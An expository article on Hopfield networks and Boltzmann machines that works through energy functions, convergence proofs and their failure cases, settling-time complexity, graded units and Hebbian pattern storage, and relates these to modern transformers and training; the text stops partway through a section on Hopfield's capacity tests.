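# Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines: what their convergence guarantees say about modern neural networks

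## Energy, stable states and three kinds of convergence

A Hopfield network is a memory made of two-valued elements, with a weighted connection between each pair. If it starts close to a pattern it has stored, a simple update rule usually moves it to that pattern, where it stops. A Boltzmann machine adds randomness to the same design. It keeps changing, but the share of time it spends in each arrangement of its elements approaches a fixed value. The physicist John Hopfield published his network in 1982, and Geoffrey Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and coworkers developed the Boltzmann machine between 1983 and 1985. Both come with proofs of convergence, and both are among the ancestors of present-day machine learning. How much of those proofs applies to current networks depends a good deal on what "converge" means.

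### Units, weights and energy

A unit is one element of a network and holds a single value. In the classical networks, the value of unit i, written s_i, is either +1 or −1. The weight J_ij sets how strongly unit j pushes unit i. The push is towards the value of unit j if the weight is positive and towards the opposite value if it is negative. A state is the full list of values, so a network of N units has 2^N states, which is more than a billion for 30 units.

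An update sums the weighted inputs to a unit, h_i = Σ_j J_ij s_j, and sets the unit to the sign of the sum, or leaves it unchanged if the sum is zero. An energy function assigns each state a number that no update can increase. Hopfield (1982) showed in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* that such a function exists if the weights are symmetric, J_ij = J_ji, and the units update one at a time. In the notation used here, it is E = −½ Σ J_ij s_i s_j, summed over all i ≠ j.

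A three-unit network that stores the pattern ξ^1 = (+1, +1, −1) illustrates this. Each weight is the product of the pattern's values at the two units it connects, so J_12 = +1 and J_13 = J_23 = −1. The pattern and its mirror image, (−1, −1, +1), each have energy −3, and the other six states each have energy +1. Suppose the network starts at (+1, +1, +1), which has one wrong value. The push on each of units 1 and 2 is zero, so they keep their values. The push on unit 3 is −2, so it flips. The network has then reached the pattern, and no further update changes it.

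A fixed point is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that nearby states move towards and stay in. Its basin is the set of starting states that end there. In the three-unit network, the stored pattern and its mirror image are both attractors, each with a basin of four states. The mirror image is an attractor because reversing every value leaves all the products s_i s_j unchanged. It is the simplest example of a spurious state, a stable state that is not one of the stored patterns.

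### The ball in the landscape

Recall is usually pictured as a ball rolling down hilly ground. Height stands for energy, each stored pattern lies at the bottom of a valley, and the ball comes to rest in one of them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' popular account of the 2024 physics prize, *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), uses this picture, and Hopfield's paper uses a similar one, a particle with friction in a well with two minima.

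The picture of a ball rolling downhill is misleading in a few ways. The states of the three-unit network are the eight corners of a cube, each with a height, and an update either leaves the state unchanged or makes it jump along one edge to another corner. With N units, every corner has N neighbours, and intuitions from two-dimensional hills become unreliable, including the one that the ball ends in the nearest valley. In Hopfield's simulations with 30 units and five stored patterns, the network reached the nearest pattern more than 90% of the time when the start differed from it in at most five units, and about 20% of the time when it differed in twelve.

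A more serious problem is that a network may have no energy function at all. Let two units have the weights J_12 = +1 and J_21 = −1, so that unit 1 copies unit 2 while unit 2 takes the opposite of unit 1. Updating them in turn takes the network from (+1, +1) to (+1, −1), then (−1, −1), then (−1, +1), and back to (+1, +1). No energy function can fall at every one of these steps, because the network returns to the state it started in. Kumar, Khina and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Points*, point out that networks with asymmetric weights generally have no global energy function. They also give a weaker guarantee that still holds. A deterministic rule on finitely many states must eventually revisit a state and repeat from there, so every run ends in a fixed point or a cycle. This is a kind of convergence, though it may be of little practical use. Kumar and colleagues construct asymmetric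 networks, with all units updating at once, in which both the number of distinct cycles and the length of each grow faster than any power of N.

An energy function is a way to prove that a network settles, but some networks settle and work as memories without one. When Hopfield gave 30 units random asymmetric weights, most runs still reached a stable state. Some fell into short cycles, and some wandered within a small region without repeating a fixed cycle, which was possible because the units updated in random order. *Dynamical mean field approach to associative memory model with non-monotonic transfer functions* (2025) covers another case, a memory whose units respond less as their input grows past a certain point. This memory retrieves patterns, although the usual energy function no longer describes its dynamics.

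### Adding randomness

If the updates are random, the network can leave a valley as well as enter it, so it becomes useful to ask how likely each state is after a long time. We can model the network as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. A stationary distribution of the chain is a set of state probabilities that another update leaves unchanged.

Suppose a single unit flips from +1 to −1 with probability 0.1 at each step, and from −1 to +1 with probability 0.3. Wherever it starts, the probability that it holds +1 tends to 0.75. At that point, the probability flowing out of +1 at each step is 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075, which equals the probability flowing in, 0.25 × 0.3. The unit keeps flipping, but its probabilities of holding +1 and −1 stay at 0.75 and 0.25, which is its stationary distribution. The mixing time is the number of steps needed to come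 within a stated distance of that distribution. Here each step multiplies the remaining gap by 0.6, so nine steps are enough to come within 0.01 from either start. Networks with many units can take far more steps.

Detailed balance means that, at equilibrium, each transition between states happens as often as its reverse. Any distribution that satisfies this condition is stationary, which makes the condition useful in proofs. But a stationary distribution need not satisfy detailed balance. For example, a chain on three states in a ring that either stays put or steps clockwise, each with probability one half, has a stationary distribution of one third on each state, yet it never steps counterclockwise. Detailed balance also does not guarantee that the chain converges to its stationary distribution from every starting state. For that, a chain with finitely many states must be able to get from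 every state to every other, and it must be aperiodic, meaning that the possible return times to a state have no common divisor greater than one.

*Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) gives the random version of Hopfield's update, which is in detailed balance with a distribution where a state's probability is proportional to e^(−βE). The inverse temperature, β, sets how strongly the distribution favors low-energy states. In the three-unit network at β = 1, the two low-energy states, the pattern and its mirror image, each have a probability of about 47%, and the other six states share the remaining 5%. At β = 0.1, the two low-energy states have a combined probability of only 33%, not far above the 25% they would have if all eight states were equally likely.

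The deterministic network worked as a memory because its starting state determined whether it ended in the pattern or in its mirror image. The random network loses this property. If it runs long enough, it is equally likely to be in either state, wherever it started. A proof that its distribution converges therefore also shows that it eventually fails as a memory, because the starting state no longer affects the distribution.

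### Where the two networks came from

These networks build on ideas from the 1940s. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a model neuron that computes a weighted sum of binary signals and outputs a binary signal. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb suggested that the connection between two neurons strengthens when they are repeatedly active together. The products in the three-unit example are based on this idea.

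Work on associative memory, meaning recall of a whole pattern from part of it, began before Hopfield, although the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences writes in its popular account that he "discovered" such a memory in 1982. The Academy's longer account for specialists, *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), cites six earlier papers on networks with feedback, published between 1955 and 1978, by Cragg and Temperley, Caianiello, Nakano, Amari, and Little (one of them with Shaw). *Learning Patterns and Pattern Sequences by Self-Organizing Nets of Threshold Elements* (Amari, 1972) described networks that keep patterns as stable equilibrium states ten years before Hopfield. Little's 1974 model had binary units that all updated together. Hopfield's paper cites both Amari and Little, and takes its storage rule from earlier work by Leon Cooper and colleagues.

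Dehghani reads Hopfield's contribution as a synthesis. Symmetric weights and one-at-a-time updates gave the memory an energy function, which made it possible to prove convergence without following all N units. Physicists already knew the formula for this function from magnetism, where it gives the energy of a set of interacting atomic magnets. Hinton and Sejnowski then used the probabilities that statistical physics derives from such an energy. On 8 October 2024 the Academy awarded Hopfield and Hinton the Nobel Prize in Physics "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks".

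### Three things that can converge

"The network converges" can be a statement about its state, about a probability distribution over its states, or about its weights.

Hopfield proved convergence of the state. The weights stay fixed, and the units update until their values stop changing. A Boltzmann machine converges in distribution. Its weights are also fixed and its units' values keep changing, but the probabilities of those values eventually stop changing. The third kind, convergence of the weights, concerns whether the weights themselves stop changing as an algorithm adjusts them during training.

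None of the three kinds of convergence implies another. The two-unit network that cycles has fixed weights, but its state never settles. A Boltzmann machine at its stationary distribution also has fixed weights and a state that keeps changing. Conversely, a network whose weights are still changing can have states that would settle immediately if the weights were frozen at any moment.

These kinds of convergence are easy to confuse because training is also described using a landscape. Each point in that landscape is a complete setting of the network's weights, and the height is the loss, a number that measures how badly the network performs on its training data. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) reports that language models move early in training from sharp regions of this landscape to flatter ones. This finding implies nothing about whether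 anything inside a trained model settles while the model is running.

The weights of large networks do not reliably converge either. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, found that training loss levelled off in large image and language networks although the weights never reached a point where the gradient, the local slope of the loss, was zero. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, trained four language models with between 124 million and 2 billion weights. They tracked each weight matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. In the smallest model, the relative sizes of these values had nearly stopped changing after about 1,000 steps, just as the loss began to fall more slowly, but the weights were still far from their final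 values. The statement that training has converged is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the loss, some summary of the weights, or the weights themselves have converged.

Researchers also use "convergence" for agreement between separate training runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The predictions first grew more alike, then diverged, and only those of the larger models grew more alike again later in training.

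### How a modern network differs

A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, differs from both classical networks in how it computes, how its weights are set, and how large it is. To predict the next piece of text, it passes its input once through a finite stack of layers, each with its own weights, and outputs the last layer's result. As Dehghani notes, it does not usually repeat one update until an energy stops falling. Attention, one operation inside the layers, does coincide in a special case with a single update of a later kind of Hopfield network. The computation always finishes because the designers chose the number of layers, but nothing guarantees that it has converged, since another layer could change the result. A Hopfield network's weights come directly from a formula that *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes as a single-shot rule, so anyone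 who has the patterns can calculate them. A transformer's weights come from gradient descent, which makes a long series of small adjustments, each aimed at reducing the loss, and uses no list of intended stable states. Hopfield's 30-unit network had 435 connections, while a large language model can have more than a trillion weights.

The classical proofs therefore mostly don't apply to an ordinary transformer. But some newer systems repeat the same step many times, and designers have built others around an energy function. For these systems, it makes sense to ask what a proof would have to establish. Five questions are enough to compare them with the classical ones.

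1. **What converges?** It may be the state, the distribution or the weights, or only some summary of them such as the loss.
2. **Under which assumptions?** Reversing the sign of a single weight turned a two-unit network with an energy function into one that circles for ever.
3. **To what?** The end may be a fixed point, a cycle or a stationary distribution. A fixed point may or may not be a pattern that somebody wanted.
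4. **How fast?** A guarantee that a run eventually repeats is compatible with a wait of up to 2^N steps.
5. **Does anyone know the end states in advance?** With three units it is possible to list them all, and even there the storage formula produced one that nobody had asked for.

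## Hopfield's 1982 network and the proof that it settles

Hopfield's proof takes only a few lines and relies on three properties of the network: the weights are symmetric (J_ij = J_ji), no unit connects to itself (J_ii = 0), and the units update one at a time. Under these conditions the network must stop changing. The proof does not establish how soon it stops or whether it stops at a stored pattern, and the results on both are less reassuring.

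### The energy change for one flip

Suppose unit k, with input h_k = Σ_j J_kj s_j, updates next. It flips only if s_k and h_k have opposite signs. We can derive the effect of a flip on the energy, E = −½ Σ J_ij s_i s_j, in five steps.

1. Units update **one at a time**, so only s_k changes, and every term of E that does not contain s_k stays the same.
2. Each pair of units appears twice in the sum, once in each order. The terms that contain s_k are therefore −½ s_k Σ_j J_kj s_j and −½ s_k Σ_j J_jk s_j.
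3. The weights are **symmetric**, so the two sums are equal, and together these terms come to −s_k h_k.
4. Unit k has **no connection to itself**, so h_k does not contain s_k and is the same before and after the flip. The terms go from −s_k h_k to +s_k h_k, which is a change of ΔE = 2 s_k h_k.
5. The unit flipped because s_k and h_k had opposite signs. Their product is therefore −|h_k|, and ΔE = −2|h_k|, which is less than zero.

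Since every flip lowers the energy, the network can never return to a state it has left. It has only 2^N states, so the flips must eventually stop. If every unit continues to be updated, the network settles in a state where every unit matches its input. This state is a local minimum of E, meaning that no single flip would lower the energy further. The argument does not depend on the order of the updates. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (Yannakakis, 2008) points out that any unit that does not match its input may be updated next. However, the order can affect which minimum the network reaches.

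A local minimum is not always the state with the lowest energy. Take four units with J_12 = J_34 = 3 and a weight of 1 between every other pair. All the weights are positive, so the energy is lowest when all four units agree, at −10. But the state (+1, +1, −1, −1), with energy −2, is also stable. Unit 1 gets +3 from unit 2 and −1 from each of units 3 and 4, a total of +1, so it stays at +1. The same reasoning holds for the other three units. To reach the lower state, the network would have to flip two units, and the first flip would raise the energy from −2 to 0.

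Hopfield's own units held 0 or 1 instead of −1 or +1, and each had a threshold that its input had to exceed. The proof still works with thresholds. In the notation used here, as Dehghani shows, each threshold θ_i is subtracted from h_i and adds a term θ_i s_i to the energy.

### Dropping one assumption at a time

Suppose two units have J_12 = J_21 = −1, so that each pushes the other towards the opposite value, and they update simultaneously. At (+1, +1) both have input −1, so both flip. At (−1, −1) both have input +1, so both flip back, and the network alternates between these two states forever. The energy is +1 in both states. Flipping either unit alone would have lowered it to −1, and the network would then have stayed where it was. Step 1 of the proof fails here because each unit responds correctly to the other's old value, but that value changes at the same moment.

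*Synthesis of Hopfield Neural Network* (2026) gives the general theorem that, with symmetric weights and simultaneous updates, the network ends in a stable state or in a cycle of length two. One way to see why is to imagine two copies of the network, A and B, where unit i of A is connected to unit j of B with weight J_ij and there are no connections inside either copy. Units in the same copy do not affect one another, so updating them all at once has the same effect as updating them one by one. The one-at-a-time proof therefore applies to the doubled network, which must settle with A in some state x and B in some state y. Updating A and B in turn reproduces the successive states of the original network, if we leave aside inputs of exactly zero. So the original network ends up alternating between x and y, or stops if they are the same.

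The choice matters to people who build these networks as physical circuits, because simultaneous updates make better use of parallel hardware. However, *Hopfield Networks in Non-volatile Memory* (2026) reports that networks updated this way often fall quickly into loops between unstable states.

Self-connections can also prevent settling. Let J_12 = J_21 = 1 and J_11 = J_22 = −2, with one-at-a-time updates. The input to unit 1 is then −2s_1 + s_2, which always has the opposite sign to s_1, so the unit flips at every update. Step 4 fails because h_k now contains s_k. A flip changes the energy by −2|h_k| − 2J_kk, which can be positive only if J_kk is negative, so *Synthesis of Hopfield Neural Network* can state the theorem for all nonnegative self-connections. The drawback of positive self-connections is that they bias each unit toward its present value, which can make additional states stable.

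The previous section's example of unequal weights, J_12 = +1 and J_21 = −1, cycled through four states under one-at-a-time updates. In that example, the two sums in step 3 cancel instead of being equal, so E is zero in all four states and cannot fall. For unequal weights in general, a flip changes the energy by −|h_k| + s_k Σ_j J_jk s_j. The first term is always negative, but the second, which depends on unit k's outgoing connections, can have either sign.

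Slightly unequal connections need not prevent settling. The energy still falls at every flip if the differences |J_kj − J_jk|, summed over j, total less than 2|h_k|. In the two-unit example both quantities are 2, so the condition just fails. A network can also settle without any symmetry. If connections run only from earlier units to later ones, a single pass through the units in order leaves the network at rest. The proof gives sufficient conditions for settling, and a network that violates them may or may not settle.

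### Large networks with random unequal weights

In his 30-unit test, Hopfield drew each weight at random between −1 and +1, with J_ij independent of J_ji. Starting from random states, the networks reached their long-run behaviour after each unit had had about four chances to update. All 50 runs with the same weights would end in one of only two or three ways. Most of these were stable states, and the rest were short cycles or wandering among a small set of states. Hopfield measured the extent of the wandering by its entropy, which was equivalent to about 25 equally likely states out of more than a billion possible states.

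Hopfield explained that with random weights, the second part of the energy change is positive about as often as it is negative and averages zero. The energy then drifts downwards with some random disturbance, much as it would in a symmetric network with slightly random updates. In another test, he stored patterns but kept only one direction of each connection. Recall errors became more frequent, but the network still had stable states. These simulations were small. He also ran networks of 100 units, which behaved qualitatively the same way, but they were slow to simulate and he did not measure them in detail.

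In theory, a very large network with asymmetric connections may never settle. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988), in *Chaos in random neural networks*, studied networks with random asymmetric connections, whose units take continuous values and change continuously in time. The behavior of these networks depends on the gain, which is how steeply a unit's output rises with its input. In the limit of infinitely many units, the network comes to rest if the gain is below a critical value. Above that value it is chaotic, meaning that it never settles or repeats and that nearby starting states move apart exponentially fast. This result does not contradict Hopfield's simulations, which used two-valued units and much smaller networks.

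The onset of chaos depends on the shape of the response curve as well as its steepness. *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network* (2024) shows that if the curve is less steep at zero than on either side of it, chaos appears abruptly. The rate at which nearby states separate then jumps to a positive value instead of growing from zero. In *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, Engelken, Wolf and Abbott calculated that a chaotic network's activity stays on an attractor with far fewer dimensions than the network has units. The network ends up on this attractor but never stops at any one state on it.

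### How long settling takes

The descent proof alone guarantees only that the network settles within 2^N − 1 flips. We can prove a much tighter bound if the weights come from the Hebbian rule, which sets J_ij to the sum over patterns of ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ (the next section examines this rule). This bound follows from the smallest possible drop in energy and the full range of energies.

With Hebbian weights, every input h_k is a whole number. Unit k flips only when h_k is nonzero, so |h_k| is at least 1 and each flip lowers the energy by at least 2.

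For the range, let M^μ = Σ_i ξ_i^μ s_i. This is the number of units that agree with pattern μ minus the number that disagree, so it lies between −N and N. Squaring it gives the sum of ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ s_i s_j over all pairs in both orders, plus N for the terms with i = j. The energy is therefore

E = −½ Σ_μ (M^μ)² + pN/2.

The energy is at most pN/2, reached when every M^μ is zero, and at least −pN²/2 + pN/2. Its range is therefore at most pN²/2, and since each flip lowers it by at least 2, there can be at most pN²/4 flips. For 30 units and five patterns, the bound is 1,125. This bound excludes updates that leave a unit unchanged. If the units update in a fixed order, however, every round before the last must contain at least one flip, so the number of updates is also modest.

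A similar argument shows that a network with whole-number weights no larger than w in absolute value can make at most wN²/2 flips. Settling can therefore be very slow only if some weights are very large compared with the smallest energy drops.

Haken and Luby (1988), in *Steepest Descent Can Take Exponential Time for Symmetric Connection Networks*, built symmetric networks that can take exponentially many steps to settle. Their update rule always flips the unit with the strongest input against its present value, which gives the largest immediate drop in energy. The network is a chain of n modules, each with the same small number of units. Each module's output reaches the next module along a fast path and a slow path, and a change arriving on either path flips that module's output. One flip entering a module therefore produces two flips leaving it. The slow path delivers the change only after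 everything further along the chain has settled, so the two flips do not interfere. A single flip at the start becomes 2^n flips at the end, more than a million for 20 modules. Each module has weights 20 times those of the next, so the largest weights grow exponentially with n, but the number of digits needed to write them grows only in proportion to n.

This particular network is slow partly because of the greedy rule. Haken and Luby found that if the next unit is chosen at random from those that disagree with their inputs, the same network settles in a time that grows only as a power of its size. But Yannakakis reports that in some symmetric networks, most starting states need exponentially many flips whatever the order. In *Steepest ascent can be exponential in bounded treewidth problems*, Cohen, Cooper and colleagues (2019) also constructed slow cases with sparse connections, where two-valued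 variables interact in an almost tree-like pattern.

These results concern the network's own flips. Another method might find a stable state faster, just as we can solve some equations without following an iteration to its end. To study this kind of question, Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1988), in *How Easy Is Local Search?*, defined a class of problems called PLS, for polynomial local search. A problem belongs to PLS if three tasks are quick, meaning that their time grows at most as a power of the problem's size:

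- producing some starting solution
- computing the value of a solution
- finding a better neighbouring solution, or recognising that there is none

Finding a stable state of a symmetric network fits this definition. The search can start from any state, the value of a state is its energy, and its neighbours are the states one flip away. A problem in PLS is PLS-complete if every other problem in PLS can be translated into it quickly and its solutions can be translated back. A fast algorithm for one PLS-complete problem would therefore give fast algorithms for every problem in PLS.

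Yannakakis and Schäffer (1991), in *Simple Local Search Problems that are Hard to Solve*, proved that finding a stable state of a symmetric network is PLS-complete, even if all the thresholds are zero and all the weights are negative. Researchers widely believe that PLS-complete problems have no fast algorithms, according to Ganian, Hoang and colleagues in *A Parameterized-Complexity Framework for Finding Local Optima*, but nobody has proved it. The exponential runs, by contrast, have been proved for particular networks, and those proofs would still hold if somebody found a different algorithm that was fast. Yannakakis compares this with linear programming, where the simplex method can take exponentially many steps under many of its rules, while other methods solve the same problems in polynomial time.

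Symmetry still makes the problem easier in one respect, because it guarantees that a stable state exists. With one-way or unequal connections there may be none, and finding one is NP-hard, a stronger kind of difficulty than in the symmetric case. The number of distinct weight values also matters, not just their size. Ganian and colleagues studied a family of problems that includes Max Cut, which is equivalent to finding low-energy states of a network with only negative weights. They showed that if the weights take a fixed number of distinct values, however large those values are, the time needed to find a local optimum grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

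Hebbian memories avoid the worst cases because their weights are small whole numbers. The hardness results matter more for networks with arbitrary weights, such as those designed to solve optimization problems.

### Where the network settles

Hopfield also ran a 30-unit network with five stored patterns from random starting states. About 85% of the runs ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, and he counted both as successes. Another 10% ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning", and the remaining 5% ended very close to a stored pattern. The energy fell at every flip in all of these runs, so the descent proof applies to the failures as well as the successes.

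The network reached some of the ten intended states (five patterns and their mirror images) much more often than others, with the most likely about 20 times as likely as the least likely. The patterns were random, and this imbalance was not designed. The 85% is also hard to interpret as a measure of memory, because a random starting state has no correct answer. The figure shows only how often the network reaches any intended state.

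Thresholds can change the end states too. In Hopfield's version with values 0 and 1, the state with every unit at 0 is always stable, because every unit's input is then zero. With thresholds of zero, the network seldom ends there, since the stored patterns have much lower energy. A uniform positive threshold makes the network more likely to end there, and it tends to do so when its starting state resembles none of the stored patterns. Hopfield suggested using the all-zero state as a signal that the starting state is unfamiliar.

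We can find out where a particular Hebbian network will settle from a given start by running it, and the bound on flips ensures that this will not take long. With arbitrary symmetric weights, the network is still guaranteed to stop, but there may be no practical shortcut for predicting where. Yannakakis reports that computing a stable state that the network's own flips could reach from a given start is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. Such problems are probably harder than any in PLS.

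### Graded units and the Cohen–Grossberg theorem

Real neurons and electronic amplifiers respond gradually, with outputs that vary smoothly with their inputs, rather than switching instantly between two values. Hopfield (1984), in *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties*, showed that an energy function also exists for such units.

Each unit now has an internal level u_i and an output s_i = g(u_i). The response function g rises smoothly from −1 to +1 and passes through zero at u_i = 0. If we leave out external inputs and set the electrical constants to one, the level changes according to

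du_i/dt = −u_i + Σ_j J_ij s_j.

The first term makes the level decay towards zero, and the second is the familiar weighted input. The energy is

E = −½ Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i ∫_0^{s_i} g⁻¹(v) dv,

where the first sum now includes any self-connections. The second term is new. It is zero when s_i is zero and rises as the output moves towards −1 or +1. Hopfield chose it because its derivative with respect to s_i is g⁻¹(s_i), which is simply u_i.

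With symmetric weights, the derivative of E with respect to s_i is −Σ_j J_ij s_j + u_i, which equals −du_i/dt. Multiplying by the rate at which each output changes and adding over the units gives

dE/dt = −Σ_i (du_i/dt)(ds_i/dt) = −Σ_i g′(u_i)(du_i/dt)².

Because g always increases, g′ is positive and no term in the last sum can be negative. The energy therefore falls until every level stops changing. This proof still needs symmetric weights, but it allows self-connections and does not require the units to update one at a time.

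All the units now change together, but the two-cycle from simultaneous updating no longer occurs. With J_12 = J_21 = −1, the two-valued units alternated because each flipped completely before it could respond to the other's flip. Each graded unit responds continuously as the other changes. If their outputs start exactly equal, both shrink smoothly to zero. If they start slightly apart and the gain is greater than 1, the difference grows until one output is positive and the other negative. The units must respond quickly enough for this to work, and Hopfield noted that signal delays in a real circuit have to be much shorter than the time its units take to change level.

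When the gain is very high, g is almost a step, the new energy term becomes negligible, and the graded network has the same stable states as the two-valued one. As the gain falls, these states move inwards from the corners of the cube, and some merge and disappear. At very low gain, only the state with all outputs at zero is left. A graded memory can therefore have fewer unwanted stable states than a two-valued one, but if the gain is too low, it loses the wanted ones as well. Dehghani simulated a network of 120 graded units with four stored patterns and a fairly high gain. A corrupted pattern settled at an overlap of 0.966 with the original, where 1 would be an exact match.

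Cohen and Grossberg (1983) had published a more general result the year before. Their theorem covers systems of the form

dx_i/dt = a_i(x_i) [b_i(x_i) − Σ_k c_ik d_k(x_k)],

where x_i is the activity of unit i. The function a_i sets how fast the activity changes, b_i describes how the unit would behave by itself, d_k is the signal that unit k sends, and c_ik is the strength with which that signal inhibits unit i. If the strengths are symmetric, each a_i is positive and no d_k ever falls as activity rises, then the system has an energy function. Its rate of change is

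−Σ_i a_i(x_i) d_i′(x_i) [b_i(x_i) − Σ_k c_ik d_k(x_k)]²,

which is never positive. To obtain Hopfield's graded network, set x_i = u_i, a_i = 1, b_i = −u_i, d_i = g and c_ik = −J_ik. Other choices give equations for competing animal populations and for the evolution of large molecules.

Cohen and Grossberg's convergence theorems, as stated, do not fully cover Hopfield's network because they apply to competitive systems, where no c_ik is negative. In Hopfield's notation, this would exclude every positive weight. But the calculation of the energy change works for weights of either sign, so the energy function still applies to his memories.

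Cohen and Grossberg also addressed a problem that two-valued units don't have. A network with finitely many states must stop once its energy can no longer fall, but the state of a continuous system might keep changing while its energy stays constant. This can happen when some units have thresholds, because a unit below its threshold sends no signal and its activity can change without affecting the energy. Cohen and Grossberg therefore needed further conditions to prove that each run approaches a single equilibrium. One is that no b_i is constant over any interval. Another limits how many equilibria the units above threshold can have, and they showed that this condition holds for almost all choices of the strengths c_ik when the functions are smooth.

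They gave two ways a network can fail to settle when it narrowly misses the theorem's conditions. One is slow feedback. If inhibition passes through an intermediate unit that takes time to respond, the network can oscillate forever, even with symmetric strengths. This happens because units respond to out-of-date values, as in the simultaneous two-cycle.

The other is a slight lack of symmetry. Cohen and Grossberg describe three competitors, each of which inhibits one neighbour with strength α and the other with strength β. If β is greater than 1, α is less than 1 and their sum is greater than 2, almost every run oscillates persistently. Both numbers can be arbitrarily close to 1, so this can happen even when the strengths are almost perfectly symmetric. In his 1984 paper, however, Hopfield cited his earlier simulations to argue that approximate symmetry would be enough in practice.

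Both views can be correct because they concern different landscapes. When α and β are exactly 1, the three competitors have a continuous surface of equilibria. Nothing holds the state at any particular point on that surface, so even a tiny asymmetry can keep it moving. A well-stored pattern in a Hopfield network is an isolated minimum, where each unit's input is far enough above or below its threshold that a small change in the weights does not flip the unit.

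## Storing patterns with the Hebbian rule

A symmetric network that updates one unit at a time always stops at a local minimum of its energy. To work as a memory, it also needs weights that place those minima at chosen patterns. The Hebbian rule sets the weights with one formula:

J_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ for i ≠ j, and J_ii = 0.

Each pattern adds 1/N to the weight between two units if their values in that pattern match, and subtracts 1/N if they differ. The factor 1/N, which the previous section left out, scales all inputs equally, so it doesn't change any update. The rule is local, because each weight depends only on the values of the two units it connects. It is also incremental, because storing another pattern only adds a term to each weight. But the rule doesn't guarantee that the patterns will be stable.

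### Signal and crosstalk

The overlap between a state and pattern μ is m^μ = (1/N) Σ_j ξ_j^μ s_j. It is 1 if the state is the pattern, −1 if it is the mirror image, and 0 if the two agree at exactly half the units. When the network is at pattern 1, the input to unit i is

h_i = ξ_i^1 + Σ_{μ≥2} ξ_i^μ m^μ − (p/N) ξ_i^1.

The first term is the signal, which pushes the unit towards its correct value. The sum is the crosstalk, the disturbance from the other stored patterns, and it depends on how much they overlap with pattern 1. The last term appears because no unit connects to itself. Pattern 1 is stable if the total has the same sign as ξ_i^1 at every unit.

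Two patterns are orthogonal if their overlap is zero. If all the stored patterns are orthogonal, there is no crosstalk, and the input is (1 − p/N) ξ_i^1. Every pattern is then stable as long as p is less than N.

At p = N, the weights between different units cancel out, so every unit receives zero input. For example, four units allow four orthogonal patterns: (+,+,+,+), (+,+,−,−), (+,−,+,−) and (+,−,−,+). The first two patterns each add 1/4 to the weight between units 1 and 2, and the last two each subtract 1/4, so the weight is zero. The same happens for every other pair. With all weights at zero, every state is a fixed point, so the network stores nothing about the patterns.

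Recall fails even before that. If eight units store seven orthogonal patterns, all seven are stable, but so is every other state orthogonal to the one missing pattern. Of these 70 stable states, only 14 are stored patterns or their mirror images. When the network starts at a stored pattern with one wrong unit, five units have the opposite sign from their input. Flipping any of the five leads to a stable state, but only one of those states is the original pattern, so a network that updates in random order corrects a single error one time in five. A useful memory therefore needs patterns that are stable and have sizeable basins of attraction.

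Orthogonality is sufficient but not necessary for stability. Crosstalk causes an error only if it opposes the signal and is larger than 1 − p/N. For example, two stored patterns are both stable whenever they differ in at least two units and agree in at least two.

### Three patterns that merge

With a third pattern, this can fail. Take eight units and three patterns that differ only at units 1, 2 and 3:

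| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Units 4–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | + | + | + | + |
| Pattern 2 | − | − | + | + |
| Pattern 3 | − | + | − | + |
| Majority vote | − | + | + | + |

Each pair of patterns differs at two units and so has an overlap of 1/2. When the network is at pattern 1, the signal at unit 1 is +1. Patterns 2 and 3 both have −1 there, so each contributes −1/2 of crosstalk, and together they cancel the signal. Removing the self-connection subtracts another 3/8. The input to unit 1 is therefore −3/8, and the unit flips.

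The network is now in the state where only unit 1 is negative. This state is the majority vote of the three patterns, and it is stable. At pattern 2 only unit 2 disagrees with its input, and at pattern 3 only unit 3 does. In both cases, flipping that unit also leads to the majority vote. With the factor 1/N included, each stored pattern has energy −4.5 and the majority vote has energy −5.25. The majority vote and its mirror image are the only stable states, so all 256 starting states end in one or the other. The network therefore cannot recall any of the three patterns, even though the descent proof holds throughout.

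Hopfield saw similar merging in larger networks. He stored seven random patterns in 100 units and added an eighth that differed from one of them in a chosen number of units. Two random patterns of this size typically differ in about 50 units. When the two patterns differed in 30 units, both were usually stable. At 20 units, their energy minima were usually still separate but had moved away from the patterns, and at 10 the minima had often fused.

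Correlation does not always have such a drastic effect. Löwe (1998) proved in *On the storage capacity of Hopfield models with correlated patterns* that if the correlations come from a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities at every step, the Hebbian rule can still store a number of patterns proportional to N. Under a stricter definition of storage, it can store a number proportional to N/log N.

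### Random patterns and Hopfield's tests

Random patterns are nearly orthogonal. The overlap between two of them averages zero and is typically about 1/√N in size, or 0.1 for 100 units. Hopfield called this "pseudoorthogonality". The crosstalk at a unit is the sum of p − 1 such overlaps with random signs, so its typical size is about √(p/N), compared with a signal of 1. With 100 units, this is about 0.2 for five patterns and nearly 0.4 for 15. A network that stores few patterns relative to its size therefore rarely makes mistakes.

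Hopfield tested this with 100 units by starting the network at each stored pattern and letting it run until it stopped.

- With **5 patterns**, the stored patterns were almost always stable.
- With **10 patterns**, he estimated from the size of the crosstalk that 40% would be recalled without error. In the simulation it was about 60%.
- With **15 patterns**, about half the runs stopped with fewer than five wrong units, and the rest ended far from where they had started.

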